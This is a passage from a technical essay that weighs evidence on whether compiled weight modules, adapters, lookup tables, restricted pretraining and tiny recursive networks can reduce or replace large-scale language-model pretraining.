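This is an advantage when examples are scarce. Full fine-tuning of the small classifier needed 4,096 noisy and 4,096 clean images to match a program that had 64 of each. But the classifiers could already recognise the objects in clean photographs, so the noise modules remove an obstacle more than they add an ability. Li and colleagues list as future work programs that build representations a network lacks.

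Teaching a model facts also relies mostly on abilities the host already has. Rivadeneira Quintero describes a project by Zavo that taught Qwen new facts and rules by editing its weights. The edits worked for facts and rules the model could already use when they appeared in its prompt. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) applies this to whole tasks. An agent receives sixteen examples and has to change the model so that the model can do the task without seeing them. *IWIBench* (2026) tests whether agents can change the meaning of a word or update a piece of information in Gemma 3 4B.

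A system seems able to handle large numbers of facts, at least if it stores them outside the main network. Kim attached a separate layer for new facts to the table-based language model and made 10,000 changes in a row. Afterwards the model answered 99.9% of the questions correctly, and 97.4% when they were reworded. Fine-tuning and LoRA recalled at most 36.3% and ruined the model's ability to predict text. Adding each fact took 12 milliseconds. At that speed, adding 30 million facts, the number of assertions Cyc had, would take about four days, although nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

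### Many modules in one model

The Qwen model with five modules satisfies the modest version of the composition premise, because all five kept working and the rest of the model behaved as before. But Rivadeneira Quintero chose those modules from a larger group. Five of the 50 sessions on multiplication and the benchmark tasks ran out of time without producing a module, and four of the 45 finished modules had side effects. The worst changed the model's preferred next token on unrelated text 44 times in every 10,000, and another lowered an instruction-following score by 2.2 points.

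A module could be added only if combining it with the others changed no answers on the practice problems. The rule was introduced after a module whose gate opened at every line break ruined object tracking during development. In Gemma, no multiplication module could meet the rule when combined with object tracking, so the final Gemma model has only four modules.

Five tasks make ten pairs in each host, so one pair in twenty conflicted. The sample is far too small for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a library of a thousand modules would contain about 25,000 conflicting pairs. Better gates might lower the rate considerably, and many conflicts would be easy to repair, but someone would have to find them first.

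Li and colleagues observed a conflict of this kind in their small image classifier. They installed a noise module and then ran a low-contrast program that Claude had written for the original network. The program looked for neurons that were idle on clean images and took over the two that held the noise gate, which broke the classification of 1,224 of 4,000 noisy images. Six programs that Claude wrote for the edited network avoided those neurons and preserved the noise module. Whoever writes a new module therefore has to know what was installed earlier, which takes more work as the library grows.

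Agents can do some of this maintenance. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) hid two or three faults in each of 42 pretrained networks and gave agents 25 minutes to restore performance. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance, but most of the 19 models tested recovered between 10% and 38%. Agents usually found the faults, but they often undid a correct repair because the score didn't improve until they had fixed the other faults. This mistake would be just as easy to make in a model with many interacting modules.

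Size may also become a problem. The five modules in Qwen allocate about 266 million new weights, nearly a fifth of the host's own count, though many of them are zero. At that rate, roughly a hundred modules would make the model as large as the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Storing only the nonzero weights, as Sah does, would make the modules much smaller.

None of these experiments tests the stronger version of composition, in which one module's output becomes another's input. The modules in Qwen share a model but are never used together on a problem. Software libraries are powerful because programmers can combine their functions in ways the libraries' developers never planned, and nobody has yet shown that modules written into weights can be combined this way.

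### Dependence on pretraining

Every language model that received a module in these studies had already been pretrained. Pretraining supplied the representations of words and digits that the modules took as input, and all the abilities that the modules did not cover.

Some modules need very little of this. Sah adjusted the arithmetic circuits to a host from its weights alone, without running any text through it, and they still got 96.3% and 97.0% right. A barely trained model could probably multiply with such a circuit too, but it would be poor at detecting when multiplication was needed. The 257-weight edit for "jump" needs much more, because it was enough only for a network that had already learned how the rest of the command language works.

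This affects the cost premise because the inequality given earlier treats the cost of the core and the average price of a module, c, as independent, but c probably rises as pretraining falls. The skills that stay cheap to add to a weak host are mostly those that ordinary software has handled for decades. None of these studies varied the amount of pretraining in the host, so no one knows how steeply c rises. The results support the add-on claim, but without that measurement they provide almost no evidence about the reduction claim.

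The AI agent that wrote Rivadeneira Quintero's modules was itself pretrained. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests that frontier models generally write weights as Astra did for Breakout, by working out a program first and then translating it. In its tests on unpublished games, the networks that the models wrote performed nearly as well as the models' own Python programs, but never better. If this is right, an agent can write into a network only what it could already have written as code, and most of what it knows about writing code came from pretraining.

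Sah's compiler runs without a language model, so writing modules doesn't strictly require a pretrained one. But the compiler covers only arithmetic and simple logic, where people worked out the algorithms long ago. A person also told the agent what to compute for each of Rivadeneira Quintero's modules. The proposed next step is to give the agent only the task's format and some practice problems, and let it discover the rule. If that worked, people would need to specify less, but the pretrained agent would become even more important.

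## Compiling task descriptions and text statistics into models

Every module that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote carries out a rule that can be stated exactly. Deciding whether an email is urgent is a harder test of the coverage premise because, as with recognizing handwritten digits, nobody can state the rules. In 2026 several groups built systems that turn a description of such a task, or a large body of text, into adapters or tables that a model can use. The developers call this compiling, but if nobody wrote down the rules, the information in the adapters and tables must have come from another source.

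### From a description to an adapter

Zhang and colleagues call their system Program-as-Weights. A developer describes a function in plain English, and the system produces an adapter, in this case a LoRA, that makes a small language model carry it out. Suppose the description is "Classify if this email requires immediate attention." The system then works in three steps:

1. A language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description as fuller instructions and adds a few worked examples.
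2. Another model of the same size reads both versions and outputs the adapter in a single pass.
3. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, runs the function. It loads the adapter, reads the rewritten instructions and an email such as "Need your signature by EOD!", and answers "urgent".

Compiling takes about two seconds. The function then runs on a laptop without an internet connection. All functions share one compressed copy of the small model, which takes up about 430 MB, and each adapter adds 23 MB.

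The rewriting step helps most with careless descriptions. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when the descriptions were full of typing errors, compared with 1.6 points when they were clean.

The second step is more surprising. An adapter has about 38.5 million weights, and developers normally need a training run to find them. The compiler doesn't choose them one at a time. A LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For each type of matrix in the small model, the system stores 64 ready-made versions of A and 64 of B, and the compiler decides only how much of each to use:

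A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₆₄A₆₄

An email filter and a date converter combine the same components in different proportions. More flexible designs all did worse, and Zhang and colleagues can't explain why.

The components of the adapters, and the compiler's method of combining them, were learned by gradient descent on FuzzyBench, a dataset of 10 million examples. GPT-5.2 generated all the examples by writing descriptions of functions in more than 800 categories, then eight inputs with correct outputs for each description. In training, the compiler produces an adapter from a description, and the small model uses it to attempt the function. The error then passes back to the compiler through the small model, whose weights stay fixed.

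These adapters get their behaviour from fitting examples, although the examples belong to other functions and the compiler has to generalise to the new one. They therefore aren't compiled modules in the sense that Percepta's interpreter is. The coverage premise requires a specification that nobody first had to fit to data, and Program-as-Weights doesn't provide one.

### How good the adapters are

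The main test used functions absent from the training data and included only examples where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini agreed on the answer.

| How the function was run | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B with the description only | 9.8% |
| Python code written by a language model | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned on the same dataset | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with the description only | 68.7% |
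| Qwen3-0.6B with a compiled adapter | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b with the description only | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with the description only | 96.1% |

The main result is that the small model beats Qwen3-32B, which has over fifty times as many weights, while using about a fiftieth of the memory. The choice of Qwen3-32B for comparison matters a good deal, since gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, did much better than both. The test also closely resembles the training data because GPT-5.2 wrote both, which also inflates GPT-5.2's own score. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, the adapters and Qwen3-32B did about equally well, but each gave the expected answer only about half the time (50.7% and 51.9%).

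The Python row is the most relevant to coverage. Ordinary code that a language model wrote for the same functions was right about half as often as the adapters. The Python scored 50.4% at judging whether Yelp reviews are favourable, which is no better than guessing, while the adapter scored 95.8%. A coding agent that could test and revise its programs would probably improve on these single attempts, but it would still have to express the tone of a review as rules.

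Qwen3-0.6B classified 89.6% of the Yelp reviews correctly without any adapter, so most of its ability to recognise a favourable review also came from pretraining.

### Training when the fast compiler fails

The fast compiler takes two or three seconds for every function, which isn't enough for some functions. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) adds a short training run that starts from the fast compiler's adapter. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, write examples of the function, and gradient descent uses them to adjust the adapter for 100 steps. This takes about 51 seconds in total on a fast graphics chip.

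They tested this on functions for which the fast compiler had produced no exactly correct answers. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer was right in substance, so harmless differences in spacing didn't count as errors. The fast compiler scored 22.4% and the trained adapters 83.6%. The choice of functions guaranteed a low score for the fast compiler, so the gain on ordinary functions would be smaller.

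In two further experiments, a better teacher improved the adapters more than a much larger set of examples did. With 3,600 examples, all written by GPT-5.4 mini, the adapters scored 74.6%. When GPT-5.5 wrote a third of them instead, the score rose to 85.1%. Increasing the number of examples fivefold, from 1,440 to 7,200, added only 4.5 points. The difference is what one would expect if each adapter, which is distilled from the teacher for a single function, mainly stores what the teacher knows about the task.

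The trained adapters provide a working example of one module's output feeding another, which the arithmetic and puzzle modules lacked. Deng and colleagues built a website assistant from 30 compiled functions, 28 of which handle live questions. If a student asks what changed about an assignment, one function decides whether the question needs a link or a written answer. Another drafts an answer from the course page. Meanwhile, ordinary search code finds a relevant forum post, and a third function answers from that post. A fourth function then chooses between the two answers or combines them.

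The functions can work together because they exchange plain text and each has its own adapter, so they can't damage one another inside the network as Rivadeneira Quintero's modules sometimes did. Some of them also route questions by sorting them into categories. But the developers designed the decision tree in advance, and they leave systematic user studies to future work. The assistant is good evidence that learned modules can form a useful program, but weak evidence that a system could assemble one for a task its developers hadn't anticipated.

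### A language model built partly by counting

Kim's language model gets most of its stored information from text, without a teacher that writes examples. A program designed by Gemini 4 Neon reads 31.8 billion tokens of educational web pages and counts which tokens tend to appear together. Its simplest tables cover n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Suppose "salt and" occurs 1,000 times in the text and "pepper" comes next in 600 of them. The table then gives

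P(pepper | salt and) = 600 / 1,000 = 0.6

Other tables skip over intervening words, group synonyms, link related concepts or store phrases and facts as explicit rules. The model has eighteen sources of predictions, four of which use only the current document. Each source gives a short list of candidates for the next token, with scores. A transformer with 103 million trained weights learns how much weight to give each source at each point in the text. It was trained on 10 billion tokens, separate from the text that the program counted.

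Predicting text from counts is an old method, and others have applied it at a much larger scale. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an n-gram model from 5 trillion tokens and used it to improve neural language models. Kim's contribution is to have an AI write the whole table-building program and to train a network around the tables.

Kim compared the result with a network of the same size, trained on the same 10 billion tokens but without tables. The measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

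perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The tables lowered perplexity by 11%, from 52.1 in the model without them to 46.4 in the model with them.

To express this as a difference in size, Kim uses a scaling law from 2020, in which loss is proportional to N^(−0.076) for a network with N weights. The two perplexities correspond to losses of 3.837 and 3.953. The plain network would therefore have to grow by a factor of

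(3.953 / 3.837)^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.5

to match the one with tables. A loss only 3% lower is worth 50% more weights because, under this law, extra size helps very slowly.

This saving is smaller than the 97% share of stored bytes suggests. Adding half as many trained weights again would mean about 50 million more, or roughly 100 MB at two bytes each. The tables that replace them take up about 8.5 GB, around eighty times as much. However, the tables need very little computation, since the model looks up only a few entries for each token.

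The comparison also favours the tables because Kim's model drew on about four times as much text as the baseline, counting the text used for the tables. Training the baseline on all of that text might have lowered perplexity by as much or more, but it would have taken about four times the compute. The tables therefore seem to let a developer use little compute to get some benefit from text that would take too much compute to train on. That benefit would probably grow with larger tables, since perplexity improved each time Kim doubled the share of table entries the model could use.

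The tables raised average accuracy by 1.2 points across ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest gains came on tasks that depend on common associations between words and events, which counting should capture well.

Tables can do more than this if gradient descent fills them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 552 billion weights in the main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables, which the network reads through the same kind of component as Kim's. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that setting every entry in those tables to zero cost the model 36.8 points on PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects. That was about 70% of its accuracy. The model lost between 8 and 14 points on three other tests. These figures overstate what the tables add, because a network trained without them would have stored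 some of the same facts elsewhere. Still, they suggest that tables are a good place for rare facts. Comparing tables filled by counting with trained tables of the same size would show how much of that training a developer could skip.

### Ten thousand new facts

Kim's results on adding facts come from a layer separate from the n-gram tables. Writing the facts into the tables failed because the last few tokens before an answer are usually the same whatever the subject of the question.

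Each fact in the separate layer is a record containing the subject's name, the vector inside the network at the point where the answer should begin, and the answer. The record takes effect only if the name appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the current vector closely matches the stored one (a cosine similarity of at least 0.93). The layer then raises the score of the answer's first token to 1.5 above that of the model's top-scoring token, which makes it e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as that token. It does the same for each later token until the answer is complete.

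Since most text triggers no record, the side effects are small. After 10,000 edits, 98.2% of the answers to unrelated questions were unchanged, and perplexity had changed by 0.003%. Fine-tuning and LoRA pushed perplexity above 1,000.

However, the layer is closer to a well-indexed notebook than to learning. If a record names a city's new mayor, the model can answer the question of who the mayor is, even when it is reworded. But if someone asks where the city's mayor was born, the record for the mayor's birthplace won't take effect, because the question doesn't contain the mayor's name. The same problem arises if a question uses a nickname for the city. Someone also has to supply every fact, as Lenat's staff did, although adding one now takes much less work.

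### Compiling a network that someone has already trained

*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiled a small story-writing model into Qwen3.5-0.8B. An earlier project, QwenPU, had compiled a processor into a language model and run a story writer on it as an ordinary program, which took about 25,000 of the host model's tokens per character of the story. LM² builds the story writer's own operations into 40 added layers, so each character takes one token.

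Exact compilation requires an unusual story writer. All its weights are whole numbers, and each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its total input z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can reproduce such a neuron exactly:

ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

If θ is 5, for example, z = 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0 and z = 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1. The range of totals also has to stay small, because the host calculates in bfloat16, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to the limit described earlier.

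The compiled version produced exactly the same characters as the original in the tests, but everything it could do came from 73 minutes of gradient descent on 50 million characters of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that OpenAI's models wrote. Compilation only copied this trained ability into another model. It also made the ability worse, because the restrictions limited what the story writer could learn. The story writer's loss was 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU ran, so it typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 45% instead of 54%.

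The combined file is 18.1 GB, roughly eleven times the size of the host. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model could also run on the same computer and might need fewer resources.

In a small routing test, the host had to decide whether each message was asking for a story. It recognised all 30 story requests but also sent 4 of 30 other messages to the story writer, including one about the history of the Eiffel Tower. Even with only one module to choose from, a pretrained model of this size made mistakes a person wouldn't.

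### Expertise in files and code

NeoCognition, a company that Yu Su spun out of Ohio State University, stores expertise as files and code for an agent to use, without changing the model's weights. According to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*, the company argues that current agents complete tasks as intended only half the time. It wants agents to become specialists by learning as they work, instead of relying on fixed general training.

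A model still has to be capable before it can learn from experience. The cheap model in NeoCognition's own accounting benchmark is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, about 1,400 times as much text as Kim's program counted. A good result on the benchmark would therefore support the add-on claim. The files may supply knowledge of accounting, but the model needs its pretraining to read them, apply them to an untidy set of books and notice when they don't fit.

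DeepSeek's prices also help explain how such a system can be cheap. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat report on the model's launch, gives off-peak prices of $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.003 per million tokens of input stored from an earlier request. Reading 200,000 tokens of accounting notes would cost 3 cents the first time and 0.06 cents each time an agent reused them. A low cost per task would then be partly due to DeepSeek's engineering and partly to the notes.

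### What becomes cheaper

These systems would strongly support the cost premise if it concerned only the cost of adding one more module. Training a thousand adapters at 51 seconds each would take about 14 hours on one graphics chip, and the fees for the teacher models would be extra. A business that sorts millions of emails could save a lot of money by paying once for a large model to help build the filter, instead of paying for it to read every email.

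But that saving comes at run time, after the pretraining of GPT-5.2, the teachers, the two compiler models and Qwen3-0.6B, and after the training on 10 million examples. Kim's tables save some training steps, but the method needs more text than the baseline, and a frontier model designed the program.

One experiment comes closer to testing the reduction claim. Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-0.6B with GPT-2, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many weights and far less pretraining. With adapters, GPT-2 scored 54.4% on FuzzyBench, 19 points below Qwen3-0.6B with adapters but far above the 9.8% that Qwen3-0.6B scored from the description alone. GPT-2 was slightly better at detecting spam comments on YouTube, scoring 93.6% to Qwen3-0.6B's 90.4% when both had adapters. The two models differ in size and design as well as pretraining, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining.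 It does suggest that a lightly pretrained model can be good enough to run a narrow function, provided that heavily pretrained models have built that function.

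## How little pretraining is enough

Program-as-Weights got useful work out of GPT-2, but only on narrow functions that larger models had prepared. Replacing large-scale pretraining would require a core model that can take any request, pick the right module and cope when no module fits. Whether such a core needs only a little pretraining depends partly on whether we measure the number of weights, the amount of text or the range of subjects the text covers. These measures are easy to confuse. For example, Qwen3-0.6B, which ran most of the Program-as-Weights adapters, is a very small model, but Alibaba pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens, about 60,000 for each weight.

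### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known case for a small core in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the network learn from examples in a prompt and solve problems. Karpathy wants to keep the circuits and remove most of the knowledge, leaving what he calls the "cognitive core". He suspects that the knowledge does harm, because models rely on it and then do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet.

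Karpathy guesses that a core could be very good with about a billion weights, compared with around a trillion in the leading models of the time. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* gives a looser estimate from him of "a few billion". He reasons that a typical document in a pretraining dataset is junk, such as a string of stock tickers, and that a model has to be big to compress so much of it. He calls most of that compression "memory work instead of cognitive work". The core would look up obscure facts but keep some basic knowledge, since a model that had to look up everything couldn't think.

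A calculation by Patel supports the idea of looking things up. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

of storage for what the model read. For text in its prompt, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Weights are therefore a poor place to keep the details of any one document.

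The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that knowledge and intelligence can be separated so easily. He thinks a version of himself with the same raw ability but far less knowledge would be rather dumb in practice. Evidence from DeepSeek's lookup tables suggests that both men are partly right. Emptying the tables hurt the model most on obscure facts, as Karpathy would expect, but it also lowered other scores.

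Karpathy's proposal would shrink the model that runs, but it wouldn't avoid large-scale pretraining. He would train the core on pretraining data that intelligent models had cut down to its useful parts, and he expects developers would then distil the core from a much better model.

The Chinese start-up Nextie already markets a model of this kind. 量子位 (QbitAI), in *仅4B大小可端侧部署！卡帕西预言的"认知模型"被国产做出来了* (2026), presents Nextie's 4-billion-weight model as the cognitive model Karpathy predicted. QbitAI claims that it matches GPT-5.4 on "collective intelligence" tasks, which Nextie judges by five criteria of its own, such as dialectical depth, but gives no scores. Nextie made the model by applying reinforcement learning to an existing open model, so its pretraining came from that model. The article is advertising and provides almost no evidence about small cores.

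### A model trained on primary-school text

A much better experiment appeared in August 2026. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained language models from scratch on text that covers only what American children learn up to Grade 5, at about age 11. They began with a large collection of educational web pages and filtered it in several steps:

1. They discarded pages on which more than 5% of the words are ones people typically learn after the age of 12.
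2. Google's Gemini labelled a sample of pages by school level, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. Having Gemini label every page would have cost about $46 million.
3. They removed pages with notation such as exponents, roots and integrals.
4. They removed further pages containing words typical of more advanced material.

The filter was deliberately strict. On textbook passages of known grade, it rejected everything above Grade 5, along with about 65% of the primary-school passages. After filtering, 88 billion tokens remained, and the team trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion weights on them. Each model has a control with the same design, trained just as much but on unfiltered pages.

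The 5-billion-weight model writes fluently and describes gravity as "the force that pulls everything down". It also describes Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces" and E = mc² as the name of a Star Wars character.

The team tested mathematics with MathCAMPS, a set of generated problems matched to the standards for each school grade. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, LittleLearner solved nearly everything the control could up to Grade 3, and did comparably well in Grades 4 to 6. Its success in Grade 6 doesn't show that it had learned something beyond its training text, because many Grade 6 standards require the same arithmetic, only done more fluently. In Grade 7, it fell far behind on bare decimal calculations, though less so when a story led up to the calculation. In Grade 8, it solved fewer than half as many problems as the control according to the paper's main text, but about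 two-thirds as many according to the appendix.

The team then tried three ways of raising these scores.

| Change | Up to Grade 5 | Above Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the model's size from 0.6 to 5 billion weights | Large gains | Some gains in Grades 6 and 7, almost none in Grade 8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Clear gains | Slight gains, far smaller than the control's |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 34.0% to 36.8% | 6.0% to 5.9% |

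The smallest models gave the most encouraging result for restricted pretraining. At 0.6 billion weights, LittleLearner beat its control on primary-school problems, probably because a small network has little capacity and LittleLearner used none of it on calculus. This advantage disappeared at the larger sizes.

The reinforcement learning used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If all the answers in a group are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. The team therefore repeatedly selected problems that the model currently solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. This is sensible, but it excludes the problems the model can't solve at all, which partly explains the lack of progress on them. Including questions from higher grades in the training pool made no difference.

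The effect of the worked examples depended on their format. Within the curriculum, examples written as full sentences helped slightly, but terse equations halved the score from 34.0% to 17.0%, and examples with only a final answer cut it to 9.2%. The model copied the length of the examples without learning the method in them.

It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Learning from examples in a prompt tends to improve with scale, as the paper acknowledges, so a far larger model with the same restricted pretraining might learn algebra from a textbook in its prompt. The fine-tuning stage was also small, at about 46 million tokens. The controls did poorly on the advanced material too. In a side experiment with 2-billion-weight models, giving each digit its own token raised accuracy on material above Grade 5 from 4.6% to 10.3% for the control and from 1.1% to 1.8% for LittleLearner.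 Eighty billion tokens of unfiltered text is evidently also too little for a model of this size to learn Grade 8 mathematics well.

LittleLearner also doesn't refute Karpathy, because he wants to remove facts but keep methods, and its filter removed the methods of algebra too. The results are evidence against the hope that a model with a basic education can easily acquire the rest through ordinary post-training.

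Nobody has yet put compiled modules into these models, which would make unusually good hosts because the two models in each pair differ only in the content of their pretraining. Writing the same algebra module into both would show how much harder a module is to write, or how much less it achieves, when the host's pretraining included no algebra. This would be the most direct evidence yet on the reduction claim.

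### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

LittleLearner's results are also relevant to a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities or only draws out those that pretraining left behind. Pretraining a model briefly and letting it learn the rest by trial and error can work only if reinforcement learning can create new abilities.

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

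pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves some problem in 1% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@1024 is over 99.99%. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 to 60%, users will see a large improvement, while pass@1024 will hardly change.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they came from when given few attempts. With many attempts, the pretrained models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

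A high pass@k can come from luck. Many mathematics problems have a small whole number as their answer, and a model with a thousand attempts may guess it without valid reasoning. To reduce this risk, Li, Zeller and colleagues dropped types of problem with fewer than 30 different answers. They also dropped questions whose text happened to contain the answer. Scores on those questions were up to 23 times higher than on similar ones.

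Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it could then solve some problems that the original model failed to solve, however many attempts it was given.

Controlled studies suggest how both sides could be right. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on synthetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced real gains on problems just beyond a model's ability, but not on problems far beyond it. It could also transfer a skill to a new setting, but only if pretraining had included a small amount of material from that setting. This account fits LittleLearner's results, which showed modest progress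 near the edge of its curriculum and failure further out.

This is largely because a model learning by trial and error needs some correct attempts to learn from. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 62,500 will.

Reinforcement learning can create an ability from nothing in the right conditions. The PPO networks in the MIT experiments learned Breakout from random weights because even random moves sometimes hit the ball. Random tokens almost never solve an equation, so a language model needs enough pretraining to make success common enough for trial and error to begin. That amount may be well below what leading laboratories use. A model with modest pretraining might improve a great deal through a careful sequence of slightly harder problems, but each step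 would need a reliable automatic check, as an agent's search for better modules does.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

The best evidence that a model can do something difficult without large-scale pretraining comes from puzzles, most importantly the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

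Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which has about 7 million weights. It holds the question x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z, and uses one small network f to update both the notes and the answer:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The model runs this cycle three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds. Its network has two layers and runs up to 336 times, so the computation can be as deep as that of a 672-layer network. Repeating the layers adds depth without adding weights, which helps prevent the model from memorising a small training set.

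In 2025, TRM scored higher on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks than several language models with tens of thousands of times as many weights, but the comparison has changed since then.

| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion weights | Large-scale pretraining | 15.8% |
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20–34% |
| BDH-CQ, 150 million weights | ARC-style puzzles | 29.5% |
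| TRM, 7 million weights | ARC puzzles, including examples from the test tasks | 44.6% |
| STRM, a simplified successor to TRM | The same kind of data as TRM | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large-scale pretraining | 97–98% |

The last row comes from TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* (2026). On the harder ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 7.8%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that STRM improved on this by only half a point.

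CompressARC uses no pretraining and, according to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmark, no outside data. It trains a network on one puzzle at a time, looking for the most compact description of that puzzle's grids. It solves some puzzles this way, which shows that some abstract rules can be inferred without pretraining.

TRM's score is harder to interpret because its training data includes the solved examples that accompany each test task. It also learns a separate identifier vector for every puzzle. When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced these identifiers with blank or random ones in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each identifier works like a key that retrieves a small program for its puzzle. TRM therefore needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. The official procedure also runs TRM on 1,000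 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a vote among the answers, which added 10.75 percentage points to accuracy. The repeated updates contributed less at test time than the design suggests, since accuracy was 38.25% after the first cycle and 40.5% at the end.

BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, doesn't have this problem. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (*BDH-CQ*, 2026) trained it on other ARC-style puzzles, and it infers each new rule from the examples in its input without changing any weights. They calculate that it costs $0.0007 per task, compared with $0.50 to $0.60 for the leading models, though the paper elsewhere lists about $0.0027 for a run with the same score. Two outside groups reproduced the score, but their members are also co-authors of the paper.

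The paper's tests show that the ability is narrow. After seeing examples of sorting two to four bars by height, BDH-CQ nearly always sorted five correctly, but it sorted eight correctly only once in 24 attempts. It rotated a pattern and moved it to a marked place every time, but it swapped two colours in a pattern in only 26 of 72 cases, and never when it also had to move the pattern.

TRM is narrow in a different way. After training on 1,000 examples, the version best at Sudoku solves 87.4% of a set of very hard puzzles but none of the hard mazes. Another version solves 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Later models related to TRM have reached 99.9% on the same Sudoku benchmark. An ordinary Sudoku program, such as the one Percepta compiled, solves all of them without any training examples.

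These networks are therefore better evidence that modules need little training than that the core does. They cannot read a customer's complaint and work out which puzzle it contains. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* acknowledges that the model specialises in visual reasoning, while the commercial models on the leaderboard are general-purpose. The company leaves language and mathematics to future work.

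The most direct challenge to large-scale pretraining outside puzzles is *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It applies a recursive design related to TRM's to a language model with a billion weights, and trains it to complete tasks instead of predicting raw text. The paper calls the result an "empirical existence proof" that pretraining can be highly efficient, and says the model is competitive without internet-scale text. Engdahl and colleagues describe its results on knowledge, reading and mathematics as strong. If these results hold up, they are good evidence that pretraining can be greatly reduced. They would be weaker evidence that it can be replaced, because a model trained on tasks still needs a large and varied set of them with good answers, and the cheapest source of those answers is usually a larger language model.

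### What small models owe to large ones

A page of text shows a model which token came next. In the original form of distillation, a larger model, the teacher, supplies a probability for every token that might have come next, and the student learns to match them by minimising

−Σ q(t) · log p(t)

where q(t) is the teacher's probability for token t and p(t) is the student's. After "salt and", a page might contain only "pepper", but the teacher also indicates that "vinegar" was plausible and "carburettor" was not. The student gets more information from each token and less of the noise that Karpathy complains about. Many developers use a simpler version and train the student on answers the teacher has written.

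Karpathy told Patel that almost every small model is "almost certainly distilled". Published training methods support this for some of the models in the module experiments. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025), the smaller Qwen3 models, down to Qwen3-0.6B, learned to reason by imitating larger ones. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full post-training that Alibaba used for its largest models.

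DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 gives some idea of how much a teacher can add. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The same pretrained model scored 72.6% when it was trained instead on solutions written by R1. Its weights could evidently encode better methods than reinforcement learning had produced. Distillation is therefore an exception to the pessimism about post-training, although it relies on another model's pretraining.

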